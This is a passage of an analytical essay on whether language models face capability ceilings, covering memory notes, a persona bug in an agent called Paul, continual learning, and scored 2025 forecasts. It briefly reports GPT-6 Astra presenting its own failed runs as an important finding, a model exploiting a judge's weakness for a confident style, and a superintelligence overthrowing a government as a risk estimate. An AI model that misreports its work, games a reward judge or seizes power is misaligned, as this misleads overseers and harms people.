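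How much a memory system helps also depends on the model. In its announcement of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reports that the model played the card game Slay the Spire with and without files for notes. The files improved its performance three times more than they improved Opus 4.8's. This is only one game, and the announcement doesn't separate the effects of scale and training, but the result suggests that newer models are getting better at writing useful notes or using them.

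### When the facts change

Suppose a doctor finds in March that the daughter can safely eat almonds, though not peanuts. If the system only adds notes, the store will contain two conflicting notes, and a search may return just the old one. The software can overwrite the old note, but then the original is lost if the new one was a misunderstanding. It can also keep both notes with their dates and have the model use the later one, but that fails if the later remark was about a different child. If a mistake could cause harm, the assistant should ask the user which note is correct.

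Some notes go out of date without anything later contradicting them. "Recovering from an operation" may be true in December and false by June, and the user may never mention it again. A stale note can be worse than none, as the outdated reminders in Zhu and Yuan's study were.

Several benchmarks test long-term memory. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) describes LongMemEval, which uses histories of roughly 115,000 tokens to test whether a system picks up updated facts and declines to answer when it lacks the information. At 20,000 tokens a day, such a history covers less than six days of conversation, and it fits inside many current context windows. A model can therefore do well by reading the whole history, without choosing what to remember. BEAM's histories go up to 10 million tokens, or about 500 days at the same rate.

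These benchmarks grade answers, but an agent also has to act on what it knows. *When Does Memory Help?* therefore introduces MERIT, a test that checks the final state of a simulated world. An agent that could state a customer's new address but sent the parcel to the old one would pass a test that only grades answers but fail one like MERIT.

### A persona that didn't come back

A system can also store a persona correctly but fail to restore it. In February 2026, an always-on personal agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, answered a greeting on Discord by referring to Paul as someone else. It also claimed that it couldn't send messages there. Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated the incident in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*

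When the system prompt contained Paul's description at every turn, the agent never failed in 46 trials, one of which replayed the original incident word for word. This is evidence against the first explanation considered, that the persona had been gradually weakened by dozens of "heartbeats", automatic messages that prompt the agent to check whether anything needs doing.

The real cause was a bug in the software, which sent Paul's description when it created a session but not when it resumed one. In a test that recorded what the model received, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478 on the second turn. The instruction to be Paul was missing, but the model still received the complete conversation history, including everything it had written as Paul.

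When the description was missing on resumed turns, 37 of 40 sessions failed, compared with none of 20 when it was always present. All ten sessions with a single heartbeat failed, and 15 heartbeats did no more damage. When a rich conversation with a person came just before the description disappeared, none of 20 sessions visibly lost the persona. Restoring the description worked in all 25 sessions where Fraile Navarro tried it, including five where the agent had already begun to treat Paul as someone else.

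Some failures were hard to see. After a user corrected it, the agent behaved like Paul again in 13 of 37 sessions. But when asked "who am I talking to right now?" in sessions that seemed to have recovered, it answered as Paul in only 1 of 18 attempts and as Claude in the rest. With the description in place, it answered as Paul in all 17 attempts, while mentioning the underlying model. In a further test, the greeting left out Paul's name. All ten agents replied without visible confusion, then identified themselves as Claude.

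"Claude" is a truthful answer, and the part of the system prompt that remained was written for Claude, so the model was following the instructions it had. The study covers only one model in one software setup, but it shows that a persona's presence in the history doesn't guarantee that the model will act as that persona, and that ordinary conversation can hide the change. Sending the same text every time fixed the problem, and the developers of the affected software have since made that the default.

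### Learning by changing the weights

Developers could instead let the model's parameters, or weights, change during use, an approach called continual learning. The system would train the model a little further on each day's conversations, so that the model could carry something over without taking up any context.

Storing a separate full model for every user would be very expensive, but the system can store a small correction. If W is a square table of weights with 8,192 rows and columns, it has about 67 million entries. Training can leave W alone and learn two thin tables, B with 8 columns and A with 8 rows, so that the model uses

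W + B · A

B and A together have about 131,000 entries, or 0.2% as many as W.

The main attraction of updating a model's weights is that they can hold things that are hard to put into a note, such as how an experienced colleague lays out a budget. A correction could also become a lasting habit, which is what Natangelo asks for. For single facts, notes are usually better, because training on one sentence about nuts may not teach a model to apply it to a cake, whereas a note in the context is available when the model answers.

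Training a model on its users' conversations carries considerable risks. Networks that train on new material tend to get worse at what they learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A user can read and delete a written note, but a single remark is hard to find among billions of weights and even harder to remove. Someone could deliberately feed the model misleading conversations. Training can also change behavior unrelated to its subject, as it did in the models that learned to write insecure code. A developer who tests one model before release would soon have a million slightly different versions in use, none of which had gone through those tests.

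### Does continuity need an inner state?

For a system to have continuity, Natangelo requires that past commitments influence it "beyond what is reconstructible from the local prompt". Read strictly, this rules out every assistant that works from notes, since the notes are part of the prompt, even one that kept every promise and remembered every allergy for ten years. The claim that stateless models can't have continuity is then true by definition, and no user could tell such an assistant from one that met the requirement.

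If continuity means consistent behaviour, the parent's assistant has it when it keeps nuts out of both this year's cake and next year's, and when a correction made in March still holds in June. Experiments can settle whether a system can do this. Natangelo compares language models to people with Korsakoff syndrome, who can talk fluently but can't form new memories and may fill the gaps with invention. Unlike someone with that condition, who might forget to look in a notebook, software can check its saved notes every time.

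Judging a model by its behaviour has to involve more than checking that a conversation goes smoothly, though. Paul's agent replied normally and then gave a different name when asked, and the models in the guessing game could give sensible answers without having chosen a number. In both cases, adding the missing text to the context fixed the problem, so neither case is evidence that an inner state is necessary.

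The harder cases involve knowledge that nobody thinks to write down. An old friend knows that you go quiet when you are worried, but may never have put it into words. If notes preserve facts but not this kind of knowledge, an assistant could have a complete record of someone's life and still treat them like a new acquaintance. A behavioural test could detect this, but it would have to run for months and measure more than recall of facts.

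## What have these arguments predicted, and how have the predictions fared?

Anyone who believes in a ceiling predicts that later models will still fail at something. Several sceptics published forecasts in 2025, some of which can be checked against the models of late 2026. Most of the forecasts are about whether language models will become generally capable, and they hardly mention intent, ethics or persona. They are still relevant because they rest on the same reasons for doubting scale.

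### Three sceptical forecasts

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, has argued since 2022 that deep learning is hitting a wall. In February 2025, he wrote in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) that pure scaling had failed to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). Developers had started letting models reason for longer before answering, but Marcus thought this was "probably not enough". Developers were all demonstrating the approach on mathematics and code, where software can generate huge amounts of verified training data, and he expected it to work poorly in the open-ended real world. He also made a financial forecast: "Expect a major correction, possibly soon."

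In March 2025, Thane Ruthenis published *A Bear Case* on the forum LessWrong. Ruthenis expected GPT-5 to be an even smaller improvement than GPT-4.5 had been, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 to bring "nothing paradigm-shifting". Ruthenis also predicted that reinforcement learning would "not meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification". The post included specific predictions about mathematics, and Ruthenis said the other predictions might no longer hold if AI solved mathematics.

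Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, wrote in 2023 about the view that language models would plateau before they could transform the world. In June 2026, he stood by the argument but regretted the word "plateau". Language models might keep improving at some things while remaining bad at others that matter more. Chess programs, for example, keep getting stronger, and nobody expects them to take over the world. On a test made up half of chess puzzles and half of sports trivia, a chess program would stay at about 50% however much its chess improved.

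This version is more careful but harder to test. A plateau would show up as a flattening curve, but the revised claim is compatible with any amount of progress in mathematics. To test it, its supporters have to name what language models will always be bad at. Byrnes names the research needed to invent a new kind of AI, and applies the claim even to models with much more reinforcement learning.

### Scoring the predictions

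The predictions about mathematics are the easiest to check. Ruthenis, a sceptic, mostly expected AI to beat FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems, by the end of 2025. The leading models still failed most of it at that point, so he had overestimated their progress. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

Ruthenis also doubted that longer reasoning would lead to solved mathematics. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recounts in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that by autumn 2026, AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours and produced hundreds of other important results. Ruthenis didn't define "solved", so it is unclear whether this counts. Patel also quotes Toby Ord's point that there is very little evidence yet of AI asking powerful questions or founding new fields. Still, these results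 go far beyond what the forecast led readers to expect.

The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Marcus cited in 2025, is one example of the change. Litt had exposed "massive hallucinations" in OpenAI's Deep Research, but by August 2026 he saw "the start of a massive explosion of mathematical outputs" (Litt 2026, *The End of Mathematics*). He was speaking at a workshop whose premise was that AI would become robustly superhuman at mathematics, and was imagining how mathematical progress might stall anyway.

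Ruthenis was also pessimistic about agents, which in early 2025 got stuck in loops when playing games. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty.

| Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Marcus: scale alone won't produce AGI | Can't be scored, because developers now combine scale with other methods |
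| Marcus: longer reasoning will work poorly in the open-ended real world | Partly right |
| Marcus: a major correction, "possibly soon" | Too vague: no size or date |
| Ruthenis: GPT-5 will be a smaller step than GPT-4.5 | Too vague: no agreed measure |
| Ruthenis: nothing paradigm-shifting up to GPT-6 | Wrong, unless it covers only pretraining |
| Ruthenis: AI will probably beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | Wrong: it took until 2026 |
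| Ruthenis: longer reasoning won't lead to solved mathematics | Mostly wrong, though "solved" is undefined |
| Ruthenis: reports of AI making discoveries by itself will prove misleading or cherry-picked | Wrong for mathematics |
| Ruthenis: scaling will do little for agents on long tasks | Wrong so far |
| Ruthenis: no broad autonomous agents from current methods by the 2030s | Not yet due |
| Byrnes: language models will always be worse than people at inventing a new kind of AI | Not yet refuted, and has no end date |

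Ruthenis dismissed "meaningless benchmark jumps" in advance, so no test score could have counted against the forecast for GPT-5. The forecast for GPT-6 appeared under the heading of pretraining, separate from reinforcement learning. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to work on both, so its success doesn't show what a much larger pretrained model would have achieved without reinforcement learning.

### How much does the record of failed limits prove?

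Carlini, a machine learning researcher, argues in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025) that researchers have a "poor track record" of predicting what language models could never do. Carlini made one of the failed predictions around 2021, thinking it obvious that training on next-token prediction could not produce coherent text across more than a few paragraphs.

Carlini's main argument is that no known law limits language models the way physics stops a hot-air balloon from reaching the moon. Carlini therefore asks sceptics to name, in advance, a task that would change their minds if a model did it. Carlini also offered to write a joint paper with anyone who had a set of tasks that are trivial for people but supposedly out of reach for future models, then wait a year or two for the result, and gave the models about a 70% chance of succeeding.

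Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that even the most sceptical computer scientists used to say they would worry once AI solved Millennium Prize problems. Now that it has, he objects to a "shell game" in which people set a new threshold each time AI passes one and deny that they ever set the old one.

This is a good reason to distrust confident claims about limits, but it's weaker evidence against a ceiling than it may seem. When people give examples of what models can't do, they usually pick tasks just beyond the models of the day, because those are the failures they can see. Later models would soon manage those tasks even if there were a limit further on. Optimists have made bad forecasts too. Marcus cites Elon Musk's projection that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. Carlini cites Marvin Minsky, who said in the 1970s that a machine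 with average human intelligence was three to eight years away.

Carlini, who was about to join Anthropic, still believed that something fundamental would get in the way of exponential progress, but had no idea what. The advice to commit to predictions in advance is useful whoever turns out to be right. For example, a sceptic about intent inference could predict that no frontier model released before 2028 will keep at least 95% of its single-message score when a request is split across several messages.

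### A change of mind, and a longer timeline

Patel was fairly sceptical until recently. In June, Patel (2025, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*) called continual learning "a huge bottleneck". In December, Patel (2025, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*) was "moderately bearish in the short term". Developers were training models in one skill after another, such as using a web browser, and Patel thought this approach was doomed if a system that learned like a person was close.

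By November 2026, Patel had come to expect AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics was a major reason. Mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs, but an AI developer mainly wants to know whether a new training recipe produces a better model. Patel therefore thinks the ability to work steadily through well-defined problems will be even more useful in AI research than in mathematics.

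In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor", and that AIs are still worse than people at almost everything. Patel has not concluded that present models have good judgment, but forecasts that AIs good at research will find whatever is missing. That forecast is compatible with the claim that scale alone isn't enough, but not with the expectation that the gap will last for decades.

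The same month, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave a longer timeline, with a median date of 2040 for full automation, in a discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises their main disagreement as the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil puts that chance at around 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

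Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about what would happen if better AIs were used to make still better AIs while the supply of chips and human-made data stayed roughly fixed. Kokotajlo thinks this feedback loop would probably speed up progress a lot. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin to be confident that the loop would run for long before stalling. Neither position depends on a ceiling. Erdil expects that in 2027 AIs will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed. We can check both predictions in a year, but we will learn little from them about ethics or persona.

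### Why mathematics and code moved first

Sceptics and optimists largely agree on why progress is uneven. In mathematics and code, software can often check whether an answer is right, so a model can try a problem thousands of times and learn from the attempts that succeed. Nobody has a program that can check whether advice was wise or a summary was what Maria needed.

Developers can use another model as a judge, but training can exploit the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good answers, 20% of ordinary bad ones, and 95% of bad ones written in a certain confident style. At first, training helps, because good answers earn more reward than ordinary bad ones. But once the model starts using the confident style, further training makes its answers worse, because that style earns the most reward. A sound proof checker accepts no false proofs, so training against it can keep improving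 answers for much longer.

This explanation predicts a limit that depends on the quality of the judge. It also suggests that only some parts of the three abilities are hard to check. Software can check whether a model used all the facts in a request that arrived in pieces, and Chen and colleagues removed most of the drop on mathematics problems using this kind of check. Software can also check whether two answers to the same dilemma agree, without determining which is right. Abdulhai and colleagues showed that a judge model can score whether a reply fits an assigned persona. It is still hard to check whether a consistent verdict is a good one, or whether a user who never complained got what they wanted.

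### Testing the explanation on real work

Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work are useful here because people graded the output by the standards that apply to employees. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported the first results in *We tried to automate Epoch*, covering 11 tasks that included designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Of the six models tested, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the grading criteria on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model.

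Models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that involved judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart. This was partly a failure of intent inference, since the examples were there to show what the client wanted. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with such a low token limit that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models.

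Hong's November study, which included the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had the same overall result. None of its six models met the standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. That fits the checkable-answer explanation, because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade. But it isn't evidence of a ceiling, since a model can improve a lot and still fall short of the standard.

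There has also been some progress that isn't reflected in the finding that no model met the standard. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt. If researchers remove tasks once AI can do them, models will keep failing the test even as they improve. But a score of 65% doesn't mean that AI can take over 65% of the work, because the criteria it failed to meet may be the hardest ones, and someone still has to find and fix the mistakes.

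Evidence of gains in creative work is more informal. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asked Fable 5.2 for the most impressive thing it could make for the newsletter's readers. From a single prompt, it produced a video that Mollick thinks shows creativity, judgment and playfulness. Mollick thinks the model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but no longer because of simple errors or hallucinations. The praise is one person's opinion of one video, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that training on checkable problems improves nothing else. Patel similarly points out that reasoning models, which developers first tuned on school mathematics and simple code, are now useful in many other domains.

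Checkability doesn't explain everything, either. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether models could discover a machine learning technique as good as one from a recent human paper the models had never seen. Software can measure how well such a technique works, yet the models' best efforts achieved only 15% of the human method's gains, even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. A training experiment can take hours, while a proof checker may need only seconds, so a model gets far fewer attempts to learn from. The result also casts some doubt on Patel's forecast, which depends on AI research being checkable enough for models to master soon.

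Models can improve at different rates even in two subjects with checkable answers. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics on Epoch's index but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Checkable answers make rapid progress possible, but the pace also depends on the resources each check requires and on what developers choose to train for.

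### What two measurements can show

When a request arrived in pieces, models lost an average of 39% of their score in the results that Laban and Hayashi published in May 2025, and 33% in those reported in February 2026. It's tempting to draw a line through the two figures. But the same formula can describe a steady decline or a floor:

d(t) = F + (39 − F) · r^(t/9)

Here d is the drop in percent, t is the number of months since May 2025, and F is the floor. The part of the drop above the floor is multiplied by r every nine months. The curve passes through both figures if F is 0 and r is 0.846, or if F is 30 and r is one third. For any floor between 0 and 33, some value of r makes the curve fit both figures exactly.

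| | May 2025 | Feb 2026 | Nov 2026 | Aug 2027 | May 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 39 | 33 | 27.9 | 23.6 | 20.0 |
| Floor at 30 | 39 | 33 | 31.0 | 30.3 | 30.1 |

A third measurement in November 2026 would barely have distinguished the curves. If its standard error were two points, the 3.1-point gap between them would be only about one and a half standard errors. By August 2027 the gap would be 6.7 points, more than three standard errors.

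Even this is too hopeful, because the older models lost only about 36% when measured against the same baseline as the 33%. Starting from 36%, the two curves predict losses of 30.3% and 31.5% for November 2026, and no realistic test could detect so small a difference.

Better measurements could settle the question. Researchers would run four or five generations of models on the same tasks, with the same simulated user and baseline, to see whether improvement is slowing. They would also compare results for individual requests. If there is a floor, much the same requests should fail in every generation. Otherwise, the set of failures should keep shrinking. To find out whether scale causes any decline, they would still need models that differ only in scale.

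Even if a floor near 30% were confirmed, it would apply to models trained in the ordinary way, not to language models in general, because the small models that Chen and colleagues retrained lost far less.

Extrapolation is more useful when one method has produced many measurements, as with the length of tasks that agents can finish. Even then, it assumes that whatever drove the trend will continue. Carlini gives the example of NASA, whose share of the US federal budget rose tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four, then halved within five more. Someone who extended the trend in the mid-1960s might have expected a base on the moon. Kinniment and colleagues warn of another problem, which is that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

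### How much should a lag change a forecast?

If one of the three abilities lags for years, the effect on automation depends on how much work needs that ability and whether a person can supply it. If AI does 80% of a job in almost no time and a person must still do the other 20%, that person can produce up to five times as much (1/0.2). A lag in understanding unclear requests might therefore delay full automation by many years but delay large productivity gains very little, because in many jobs someone can write a clearer request.

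For a forecast like Erdil's or Kokotajlo's, the question is how surprising the lag would be if an intelligence explosion were coming. In terms of odds,

new odds = old odds × P(lag if explosion) / P(lag if no explosion)

How much a lag should change a forecast of an explosion depends on which ability lags. The probabilities below are invented to illustrate this. AI research depends little on moral verdicts, so we might expect a lag in ethical consistency with a probability of 90% if an explosion is coming and 95% if it isn't. Observing that lag would lower Erdil's forecast from 20% to 19%, and a forecast of 50% to 49%. A lag in long-term coherence should matter much more, because research projects last for months. If its probability is 20% with an explosion coming and 60% without, observing it would lower Erdil's forecast to 8% and the 50% forecast to 25%.

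A ceiling on language models' abilities could raise or lower forecasts of harm. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. If, for illustration, such a system had a 30% chance of doing serious harm, the overall risk would be 10%. If poor coherence lowered the chance of building the system to one in four, the risk would fall to 7.5%. If the chance of building it stayed at one in three but inconsistent ethics raised the chance of harm to 45%, the risk would rise to 15%.

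It also matters whether people notice the fault. Users are unlikely to trust an assistant with much if it annoys them every day by misreading their requests. But an assistant that changes its moral verdict with the wording of a question may seem sensible to each person who asks, and could gain a good deal of authority before anyone compares its answers.
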